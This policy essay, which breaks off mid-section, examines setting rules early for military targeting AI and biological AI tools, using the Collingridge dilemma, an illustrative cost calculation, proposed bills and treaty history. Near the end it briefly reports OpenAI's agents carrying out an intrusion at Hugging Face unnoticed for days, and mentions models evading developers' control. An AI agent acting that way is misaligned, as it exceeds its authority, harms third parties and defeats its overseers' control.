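# Setting rules for military and biological AI before the capabilities arrive

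## What it means to set rules before a capability arrives

Governments usually regulate a technology after people have used it for some time and its harms have become plain. Anticipatory governance is the attempt to start earlier, by creating rules, institutions and tests for a technology before people know its effects or have settled on how to use it. The need is pressing for artificial intelligence (AI) in defence, where armed forces have begun using it to find targets and plan operations, and in the life sciences, where researchers use it to design proteins and run experiments. In the United States, Congress has been negotiating rules for both fields during 2026 in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy.

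### What the systems do

In the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025), AI generally means software that analyses large datasets, recognises patterns, makes predictions or automates routine tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Much of this is mundane, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and the demand for rules comes from uses closer to combat.

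One of these is target recognition, in which software trained on images searches satellite pictures and drone video for objects of military interest. The Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform, draws a yellow box around a possible target on the user's screen, and a human analyst remains responsible for checking the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Once the user picks a detected target, decision-support software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike from the same screen. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let analysts ask questions about all this data in ordinary English.

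The gain in speed is very large. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, report that an Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. During the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, by CSIS's count. Cameron Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that the number passed 13,000 within weeks. None of these figures measures accuracy. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since, but the published evidence is much better on speed than on accuracy.

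An autonomous weapon system goes further than Maven because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Surveillance analysis is another use, in which software combines location records, social media posts and commercial data to reconstruct where people go and whom they know. Those people may be the country's own citizens.

In biology, general chatbots explain methods and help users work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data, which predict or propose proteins, genes or genomes. Automated laboratories then do the physical work. Some of them, known as cloud labs, rent out robotic equipment over the internet. In a "self-driving" lab, an AI system also runs the experiments. In *Bio x AI*, a set of proposals that the Federation of American Scientists collected after President Biden's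 2023 executive order on AI, the biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian points out that a dangerous design does no harm until somebody turns it into a physical agent. She therefore worries about automated labs, where a remote customer could misuse machines they could never have bought or programmed themselves, and an unsupervised series of experiments could produce something dangerous that nobody intended.

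### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic statement of the timing problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still steer it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow", a line from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

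Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but change is hard, mainly because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many others. There is also a political reason. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by the time a technology's harms show, companies and users have an interest in keeping it as it is.

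Collingridge responded to the dilemma by advising people to keep several technical options open and to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage far less with the rest of his thinking. Croy does engage with it, and objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced the monitoring of air pollution any more than they could have predicted the pollution. Croy responds to this problem by denying that ignorance is ever so complete, because most technologies are somewhere between total novelty and lock-in, where people can predict some things tolerably well.

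Many of the harms people fear from military and biological AI seem to be old ones. Armies have struck the wrong building before, and pathogens have always spread. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed risks best when they already understood how the harm comes about, even if the technology was new. But it also counts "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, and that description fits general-purpose AI models very closely.

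### Anticipatory governance and its neighbours

The term "anticipatory governance" took hold among scholars of nanotechnology in the 2000s. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) was an early statement of the idea. The standard definition, from Guston's *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010), is a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston insists that anticipating is different from predicting. People work through several plausible futures rather than relying on one forecast (foresight), bring the public into the discussion (engagement) and put social scientists alongside the engineers (integration).

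Guston places all this between two simpler responses, which he calls "doing" and "banning". His long list of what lies between them includes licences, liability, treaties, standards, testing regimes and codes of conduct.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, use "anticipatory governance" differently from Guston. They take it to mean that regulators predict where a technology is going and write detailed rules in advance, and they reject it because, they argue, governments have been terrible at such predictions. They recommend that governments instead build the expertise and legal authority to act later, and most of that would fit Guston's definition. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it is also about whether to write binding rules now or only prepare to write them.

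Anticipatory governance differs from the precautionary principle, though people often confuse the two. The precautionary principle concerns the standard of proof. Under the version states adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity*, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions forbid an activity until its promoters prove it safe. Someone can practise anticipatory governance without holding either view, for instance by paying for tests and leaving the technology unrestricted until the results come in.

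A moratorium is narrower, stopping an activity for a period or until some condition holds. Campaigners, for example, called for a halt to nanotechnology research until it met health and safety conditions. The ordinary alternative to all of these is regulation after the fact, as when governments began cleaning up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. This approach has a better record than its critics allow. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, pollution controls have tended to lag and then catch up, but this counts as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

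### Before what?

A rule can be early in three senses. It can come before the capability exists, when no one has built a system that can do the task. It can come before deployment, when a system works in a laboratory or a trial but nobody has put it to real use. Or it can come before dependence, when people use the system but could still give it up without much loss. These stages can be years apart, so a legislature that did not act before a capability existed may still have time to act before institutions depend on it.

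In the case of Maven, the military example, a law on AI-supported targeting would now come long after the capability and its use in war, and probably after the military had come to depend on it. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that, according to Stanley in September 2026, all US combatant commands use the system and it has already replaced "six, eight, ten" older ones. But he also described work still under way to bring supply chains, force readiness and budgets into the same platform. A rule on how planners may rely on AI for those purposes would come after the capability but before the military had come to depend on it.

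A military can quickly come to depend on an AI model. In November 2024, the data company Palantir, which builds Maven, announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. Less than 18 months later, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over limits on the model's use, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using another.

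Automated laboratories are the example from biology. When Alexanian wrote, cloud labs already existed and the large ones did some screening of their own, so it was too late to set rules before the capability arrived. Most biologists did not yet use such labs, though investment was growing, so rules could still be set before biologists came to depend on them. She argued that this was the right moment for guidance on screening customers and experiments. Her description is now a few years old, and there may be less time left to act before that dependence develops.

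### Four kinds of early rule

Early rules differ in how much rule-makers must know about the future. A prohibition requires the most knowledge, because it rules out a use in all circumstances. The laws of war, for example, forbid inherently indiscriminate weapons. That ban covers even weapons nobody has built yet, because it is based on a weapon's effect. Rules tied to a particular device become outdated sooner. Winter and Bullock cite the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a home-taping law that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

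A rule can require a procedure before a decision without dictating the outcome. For example, the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review certain systems before approving them. Such a procedure suits a technology whose good and bad uses are hard to tell apart in advance, though the procedure's value depends on whether reviewers ever refuse approval.

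Lawmakers can write a conditional rule now, but the duty it imposes begins only when a stated event occurs. Alexanian proposed a small-scale example in which a human would have to approve any order for a DNA sequence of concern placed by an AI system running a laboratory. Her rule requires no forecast of when, or whether, AI systems will start placing such orders, but somebody must be able to recognise one when it happens.

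The remaining kind of early rule builds the capacity to act, including that ability. Bullock (2026) lists whistleblower protections, reporting duties for companies, and easier government hiring of people who understand AI. Such measures can be cheap. In *Bio x AI*, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose proposed a federal programme to test biological AI tools for $2 million at the start and $2 million a year until 2030, plus $10 million a year for a test facility. But Winter and Bullock think recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably finish too late. Bullock concedes that a libertarian will expect a government with this capacity to soon start imagining problems to use it on.

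### Why defence and biology belong together

Both fields deal in dual-use technology, which can serve beneficial and harmful purposes, or civilian and military ones. Moulange and Rose give the example of a tool that predicts which mutations in a virus would make a vaccine work better. The same tool can very likely also find the mutations that would let the virus escape the vaccine. In defence, the armed forces have used Claude, a commercial product, for intelligence analysis and operational planning, according to Anthropic, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026). A ban on the underlying tool would therefore give up large benefits, so rule-makers have to aim at uses, users or safeguards instead.

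Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find in both fields. The Brennan Center counts at least $75 billion in Defense Department money for AI-driven programmes since 2016, not including secret ones. Some information is hidden even from the military, because contractors own the software. In 2025 the Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril was a "black box" in which it could not tell whether unauthorised users had access. In biology there is often a good reason for secrecy. Moulange and Rose want the content and results of tests for dangerous capabilities kept confidential, presumably because an attacker could learn from published results which tool to pick, but outsiders would then have to trust the testers.

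The harms may also be irreversible. Nobody can undo a strike on the wrong people, and a pathogen that has begun to spread may be impossible to contain. This makes the usual approach of regulating after harm occurs much less appealing.

Military and biological AI differ in whom the rules must bind. In defence, the rules must restrain the state itself, which also buys the systems, classifies the evidence about them and often decides on exceptions. A 2024 White House memorandum on AI in national security, for instance, let agencies waive its safeguards when these would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". In biology, the state mostly restrains others, such as AI developers, laboratories and companies that sell made-to-order DNA, and it has ordinary means of doing so. US policy on screening DNA orders, for example, began as voluntary advice and later became a condition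 on where federally funded researchers may buy DNA. The two cases overlap, since governments also run biological laboratories and private firms write much of the software that armies use.

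## The argument for acting early, and the objections to each step

The case for writing rules before a capability arrives depends on five premises:

1. The capability is likely enough to arrive.
2. Its misuse or failure could be grave and hard to reverse.
3. Rules, and the institutions that apply them, take years to build.
4. Change becomes harder once users, budgets and rivals depend on the technology.
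5. Lawmakers can write a useful rule without knowing the technology's details.

If all five steps hold, lawmakers should start now. But some steps are stronger than others, and some fit biology better than defence. The last is the most contested. Winter and Bullock accept something close to the other four and still oppose detailed rules in advance.

### Likelihood

Experts have recently tended to underestimate AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, gives two examples. In 2022 a group of specialists and forecasters put the chance of an AI system officially winning gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad at between 2.3 and 8.6 percent, but a Google system won it. Most virologists in a survey expected no AI model to surpass a top virology team on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but an OpenAI model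 had matched top virologists by 2025.

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", dismiss most such worries as hypotheticals. A more careful sceptic would say that passing a test is a long way from enabling an attack, and that lists of forecasts that were too slow usually leave out those that were too fast. Both points are fair, but "likely enough" is a low bar when the harm is large and preparation takes few resources. Even Sacks concedes that the cyber risks of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 that is unusually good at finding software flaws, are "more on the real side". Armed forces already use military targeting software, so the case for rules there doesn't depend on a forecast.

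### Severity and reversibility

Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that Mythos was in some ways an easy case. Companies such as Mozilla used a private version to find and patch flaws in their own software, and they may have needed only a few weeks' head start. If a model instead helped people make biological weapons, defenders would need vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, which take far longer to produce. Open-weight models, whose trained files anyone can download, are harder still because attackers can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

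But caution can also do grave and irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants would have prevented. They add that powerful AI might avert a pandemic or a nuclear war.

Egan and colleagues draw a different lesson from nuclear power. They note that US approvals of new reactors stopped for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and they want credible safeguards in place before an AI accident sets off a similar backlash. But Three Mile Island fits their argument poorly, because by their own account the reactor's containment worked as designed and nobody died, yet the backlash still came. The history shows that overreaction is harmful, but it is much weaker evidence that early safeguards prevent it.

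Severity also varies widely between uses. A logistics officer can correct a bad maintenance forecast the following week, but nobody can undo an epidemic that quickly.

### Lead times

According to Egan and colleagues, US federal agencies typically take two to three years to turn a proposed rule into a working one. AI can advance substantially in much less time. In January 2025 President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan, and in the 180 days before officials delivered it, the length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled. Defence planners may be in a worse position than most. Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security* reports that researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory argue that US defence planning relies on predictable timelines for new technology and cannot adapt to AI in time.

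But governments can move quickly in a crisis. Congress negotiated and passed the CARES Act, its pandemic relief law, in slightly over a week in March 2020. A president who declares a national emergency can draw on more than 130 existing legal powers, and agencies can skip public comment on a rule if they have "good cause". In 2024 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect vulnerable network software. If a crisis reliably cut the time needed to set rules from three years to a few weeks, there would be much less reason to start early.

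Events in June 2026 suggest that this speed has drawbacks. Early in the month the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model, and at the end of June it lifted both restrictions. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that in future episodes officials will either crack down, because they have no subtler tool, or give up, because they have no tool at all. An emergency order can switch off a model or send out money, but it cannot produce trained evaluators. The premise therefore seems much stronger for institutions than for statutes.

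### Dependence

This premise is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. Egan and colleagues argue that restricting AI systems with serious security implications after they are deployed is "technically, economically, and politically far more difficult". It is technically difficult once model weights are published, because copies survive any later ban. It is economically difficult when a military has built its planning around one supplier, as the Defense Department found when it fell out with Anthropic. It is politically difficult when a rival uses the same technology, because giving up a capability alone looks like weakness.

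The best counterexample, which Winter and Bullock mention, is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited the production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry depended on those chemicals, and governments still got rid of most of them, presumably because a limited number of factories produced them and substitutes existed. Dependence on a software contract can also be undone if the buyer plans ahead and writes exit terms into it. But dependence is close to permanent for open-weight models and for advanced chips that have already left the country.

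### Writing a rule without the details

Some useful rules can be written with very little technical knowledge. Examples include the ban that states adopted in 1995 on lasers designed to blind people permanently, and a duty to tell the government about dangerous test results.

Many rules need more than this, and the objection from ignorance is strongest against them. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a state-of-the-art model. The bill would not have covered the kind of model it was meant to regulate.

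Rules also fail when their wording is vague. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for sharing information about dangerous AI abilities, complained that existing definitions of such abilities are too loose. Under loose definitions, companies that fear punishment would report everything, while those that fear losing legal protection would report too little.

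Bad rules also tend to stay in force. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a mistake in a statute may last for years, as happened when a 1998 law put commercial satellites under arms-export controls. The EU's AI Act lets regulators update much of its detail, but even there the text fixes the focus on models. It is therefore often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and taken on the duties that come with it.

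The usual reply is that these failures come from writing technical details into statutes, and that lawmakers could instead set the aim and let an agency revise the definition. This is sensible, but an agency that can freely change the definition cannot assure companies that they will stay exempt. Winter and Bullock think California's legislators probably added the $100 million threshold to assure start-ups that the bill would not affect them. Voters also have less control over agencies than over legislatures, and the US Supreme Court has recently limited how much Congress may delegate. I would therefore weaken the fifth premise to say that lawmakers can often identify a harm in advance but are much less able to specify which AI systems will cause it.

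### What an early rule costs

A well-aimed rule can still do more harm than good. After the Mythos scare Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, suggested requiring developers to prove AI models safe before release, as drug makers must with new drugs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins favour some government review but think that such licensing could stifle innovation. They add that if the standards are vague, approval may depend on how well a company gets on with the White House. Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, goes further and argues for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing law and encourage voluntary standards but otherwise do not intervene.

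Critics of regulation often point to Europe. Egan and colleagues report that European organisations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 and to 5.2 percent in 2024. They also cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that the AI Act could cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by 15 percent. The Act cannot explain much of the decline, because it came into force only in August 2024. Older data protection rules and America's much larger pool of private investment may both have contributed. Egan and colleagues also say that regulation alone does not decide who leads.

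Another objection is that the rules would not bind rivals. Strict American rules against speculative risks could hold back American companies while Chinese ones carry on, and in defence the rival may be an enemy army. How much this matters depends on what the rule forbids. Requiring tests of a targeting system may delay it but also helps the army avoid using a system that fails in combat, whereas banning a whole class of weapons gives up any advantage those weapons offered.

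A national rule on civilian models mostly delays the spread of new abilities. Egan and colleagues observe that foreign, cheaper or open-weight models reliably acquire an ability soon after a leading model has it. The delay is valuable only if somebody uses it to prepare defences.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that making a rule takes 3 years and that the capability has a 20% chance of arriving at the end of any given year. If lawmakers wait for it to arrive before they start, the capability will exist for 3 years without a rule.

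If they start now, a gap opens only when the capability arrives before the rule is ready. It arrives at the end of the first year with probability 0.2, which leaves 2 unprotected years, and at the end of the second with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which leaves 1. The average gap is

0.2 × 2 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.56 years,

or 2.44 years less than with waiting.

The drawback is that a rule may be in force before anyone needs it. If the capability has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it has still not arrived after 3 years is 0.8³ = 0.512. The average further wait is then 1/0.2 = 5 years, so the expected time with an unneeded rule is 0.512 × 5 = 2.56 years.

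Let H be the harm in each unprotected year, C the yearly cost of the rule, and m the probability that a rule written early misses its target. Acting early pays when

2.44(1 − m)H > 2.56C.

With m = 0.5, H must exceed about 2.1C.

In this example, 0.2 stands for likelihood, H for severity, 3 years for lead time, and m for the difficulty of writing a rule without the details. The example leaves out dependence, because late rule-makers have the same 3 years as early ones. The table changes one assumption at a time.

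| Assumption | Early action pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example, with m = 0.5 | 2.1C |
| Yearly chance of arrival is 0.05 | 12C |
| Rule-making takes 1 year | 8C |
| Dependence stretches late rule-making to 5 years | 1.2C |
| Early rules miss 80 percent of the time | 5.2C |
| The rule costs a tenth as much until the capability arrives | 0.2C |

The formula favors early action because it counts the rule's burden only until the capability arrives, although that burden continues through the 2.44 extra years of protection. Counting those years raises the threshold from 2.1C to 4.1C. The formula also assumes that a rule that misses its target is merely useless, but such a rule could block a better one.

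Other omissions make waiting look better than it is. The example spreads harm evenly over the years, though an epidemic could do most of its damage in the first, and it assumes that officials notice the capability as soon as it arrives. For an engineered pandemic, H is probably so much larger than C that none of these corrections changes the answer, but for ordinary military software they could easily reverse it.

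### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock offer a way to shorten the delay without writing the main rule in advance. They start from four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of "transformative" AI within ten years, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. The third is that a dual-use technology of this importance will eventually need some government oversight. The fourth is that the capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

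They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on being ready. The first step is to gather information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive findings privately to the government, and outside audits would follow. This need not be a heavy burden, since they estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

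They also want federal protection for whistleblowers who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. California protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. They want competition law to clearly permit developers to share safety information with one another, and they want allied governments to exchange test results.

Other measures would strengthen the government itself. Congress would give a firm legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. Officials would write security standards to stop foreign powers from stealing model weights, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. A reserve corps of private-sector experts could help in an emergency. Congress would leave state AI laws alone until it had a replacement.

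The plan leaves the largest questions open, including whether governments should eventually license advanced models, restrict them or do nothing, and what evidence should decide this. Winter and Bullock decline to recommend broader emergency powers. A government that can force changes to a dangerous model could also use that power to punish a company that had annoyed the president, and they see the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic as an abuse of this kind.

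In the illustrative numbers, acting early still leaves an average of 1.78 unprotected years if half of all early rules miss. A government that wrote no early rule, but had prepared well enough to make one within a year of the capability's arrival, would leave only one unprotected year and would avoid unneeded rules. This assumes that the preparation is finished in time and that the government is then willing to act. A reader replying to Bullock's shorter version of the argument said that deciding when to use the option is harder than building it.

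The case for unlimited spending is less convincing. The argument is that the stakes are so high that even a 5 percent chance of a measure helping would justify its cost many times over. The same reasoning supports almost any programme and gives no way to choose between programmes.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, would rely more on private regulators that compete for AI companies' business under a government licence. Winter and Bullock reply that somebody competent must still grant and revoke the licences, and that a group of companies cannot force a member to follow its rules. Their reply seems right for biology, but their plan to give the executive more expertise fits military AI less well, because expertise does not make the executive willing to accept limits on its own conduct.

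### Designing rules for ignorance

Lawmakers who want to pass binding rules now can still allow for being wrong. The simplest way is to give a rule an expiry date, so that those who want to keep it have to make the case for renewal. But a good rule can also lapse because Congress is busy. Most of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry and demand information from it, lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it a month later. Egan and colleagues regard that law as one of the government's strongest tools for getting information from AI developers. In about a third of cases in the illustrative example, a rule that took effect after 3 years and expired 3 years later would lapse before the capability arrived, and so would protect nobody.

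A milder option is a review clause, which makes officials reconsider a rule without ending it. The government's plan for responding to major cyber incidents, which went eight years without substantive revision, shows why such reviews are needed. Egan and colleagues want quarterly reports to Congress on AI and national security, and more detailed ones after specified events. These reports would help only if Congress acted on them.

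Conditional rules address the downside of acting too soon, because their main duties begin only when they are needed. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes one such proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic has pitched to lawmakers. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster, meaning one that leaves over 50 people dead or badly hurt or causes losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

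The rule doesn't require anyone to predict when such a model will appear, but someone has to show that a disaster is imminent, and the rule never takes effect if the evaluators miss the danger. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

Another House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reports that the sponsors unveiled the bill after OpenAI's agents had carried out a hack, so a rule meant to prepare for future emergencies was itself a response to one that had already happened.

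Reporting requirements demand the least foresight, and what officials learn from the reports makes later rules less likely to target the wrong risks. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities. As of mid-October 2026, Congress had not passed any AI law.

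### Early warning

A report is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a system modeled on cybersecurity, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. "Finders", such as developers and outside testers, would report a dangerous ability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies, companies and others able to reduce the harm.

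The proposal includes a hypothetical success story. Partway through training, a company discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, and CISA confirms the result. The company tightens its security, and federal agencies use the model to find and patch the flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves very little with it. This outcome depends on the threat being one that defenders can patch quickly.

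Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, in *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security And Public Safety*, want Congress to give the coordinator's job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, and would require developers to report test results to it. *Coordinated Disclosure* warned in 2024 that the bureau was not then equipped to share such information widely across government, so the bureau's funding and legal authority would matter as much as the choice of agency.

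Getting people to report is harder. Companies fear leaks, and a researcher might break the law by showing that a model can reveal nuclear secrets. Egan and colleagues mention a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear tests because of possible liability and regulation. The Mythos ban may have made this worse. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a company that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model might now hesitate to tell officials. A duty to report would therefore probably work best alongside legal protection for those who comply.

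*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, proposes a faster process. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet intelligence and security officials every week to study incidents and near misses. They would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official, who could order tests or an emergency response. The article's main evidence is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible.

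The article also cites the warnings that officials missed before the September 11 attacks and the Challenger explosion. Such cases are easier to recognise in hindsight, and they don't show how many similar warnings turned out to be false alarms. A weekly council would need to keep track of its own false alarms, or officials would soon stop listening to it. The article presents the council as having the advantage of needing no new statute, but without one a president could abolish it at any time and companies could stop attending.

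## What earlier rules for weapons and biology achieved

Five earlier cases from weapons and biology give some idea of when rules for unfamiliar technologies work. Whether people obeyed a rule and whether it did any good are separate questions, because people can obey a rule that does harm.

### Bombs from balloons

In 1899 balloons were nearly useless for bombing because they drifted with the wind. When Austria sent explosive balloons against Venice in 1849, some blew back over the Austrian lines. But steerable aircraft were already being developed. Count Zeppelin had started building his first airship, and the US government had given the inventor Samuel Langley $50,000 towards an aeroplane that could carry a man.

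At the 1899 Hague Peace Conference, Russia proposed a permanent ban on bombing from the air. According to *Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928), the American military delegate, Captain Crozier, objected that the delegates were "without experience in the use of arms whose employment we propose to prohibit forever" and proposed a five-year limit. The Russian delegate wanted at least ten years but gave way so that the vote could be unanimous. The parties to *Declaration (IV,1)* (Hague Peace Conference, 1899) agreed not to launch "projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban applied only in wars between parties and lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting.

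The parties gave up very little by keeping the promise. Russia and Japan, both listed as parties in the Dutch Treaty Database, were at war from February 1904, and the declaration expired on 4 September 1905, the day before they signed their peace treaty. They did not bomb each other from the air, but neither had an aircraft that could have done it well.

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships could steer. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) reports that 27 of 44 states agreed to renew the ban until the end of a third conference. France, then the leading air power, refused, as did Germany, Italy, Japan and even Russia, which had proposed the original ban. Britain and the United States, which had hardly any military aircraft, accepted. In 1911 Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane near Tripoli during its war with Turkey,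 and a British MP asked whether the two sides had observed the ban. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, replied that Italy had never signed it, according to Hansard (1911).

The First World War prevented the third conference, so the 1907 version never expired. In 1942 the US War Department announced that it "is not binding and will not be observed", but the United States has still not formally withdrawn. Colonel Ted Richard, an Air Force lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute, now urges it to withdraw. He argues that the weapon may be useful, since Ukraine has been sending cheap balloons with GPS triggers into Russia.

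Royse concluded that no power in modern history had voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The balloon fits this claim well, but the claim could become circular, since any weapon can be called ineffective once states have agreed to ban it. Royse's case is stronger for the balloon because the delegates discussed effectiveness openly. Crozier told them that they had declined to restrict artillery, powders and muskets because they wanted to preserve efficacy, even at the risk of more suffering. But others spoke about the danger to civilians, and Royse accepts that public revulsion sets some limits in war, such as the one against mutilating corpses.

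In 1907 the delegates also added the words "by any means whatsoever" to an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, which extended it to aircraft without naming them. This broad wording did not keep the rule from becoming outdated. It stayed in force, but lawyers soon found its test of whether a town was "defended" obsolete. In 1923 a commission of jurists replaced that test with the idea of a military objective, in draft rules that no state ratified.

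### Blinding lasers

By 1995 several armies had worked on lasers that could blind, but none had used them widely and nobody was yet mass-producing them. The United States had sent two systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War without using them, and Human Rights Watch later identified six more laser weapon programmes in US military laboratories. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) listed eight countries that the Red Cross and others believed were doing research, including Britain, China and Russia.

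The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons. In January 1995 its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The Defense Department changed its policy that September, and states adopted the ban in Vienna in October.

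The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, or to transfer them to anyone. It also requires them to take feasible precautions, such as training, against blinding people with other lasers. The ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate use, or aiming a laser at an enemy's optical equipment. This wording largely resolved Matheson's objection, because armies could give up the weapon and keep their rangefinders and target designators. States may still develop and own blinding lasers, and no inspectors check what they have.

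When the protocol on blinding lasers came into force in July 1998, the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed on the battlefield, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). That may be slightly overstated, because the Red Cross had earlier described a US soldier blinded in 1991 by a flash from an Iraqi bunker as one of the first known victims. But no army has openly adopted a purpose-built blinding laser since the ban.

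Scholars and campaigners disagree about what this success proves. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with a Harvard law clinic in 2015, presents the protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons, which are now being discussed in separate treaty talks. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replies that the comparison ignores crucial differences between the two weapons. The sceptical explanation of the laser ban follows naturally from Royse. Armies gave up very little, because a soldier close enough to aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot him.

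There is some evidence against this. The US Marine Corps had a "validated requirement" for a laser weapon in 1995, and US military lawyers had concluded that deliberate blinding was legal. The Red Cross believed the weapons were close to large-scale production. At least some soldiers therefore thought them worth having, though a requirement does not show how many an army would have bought.

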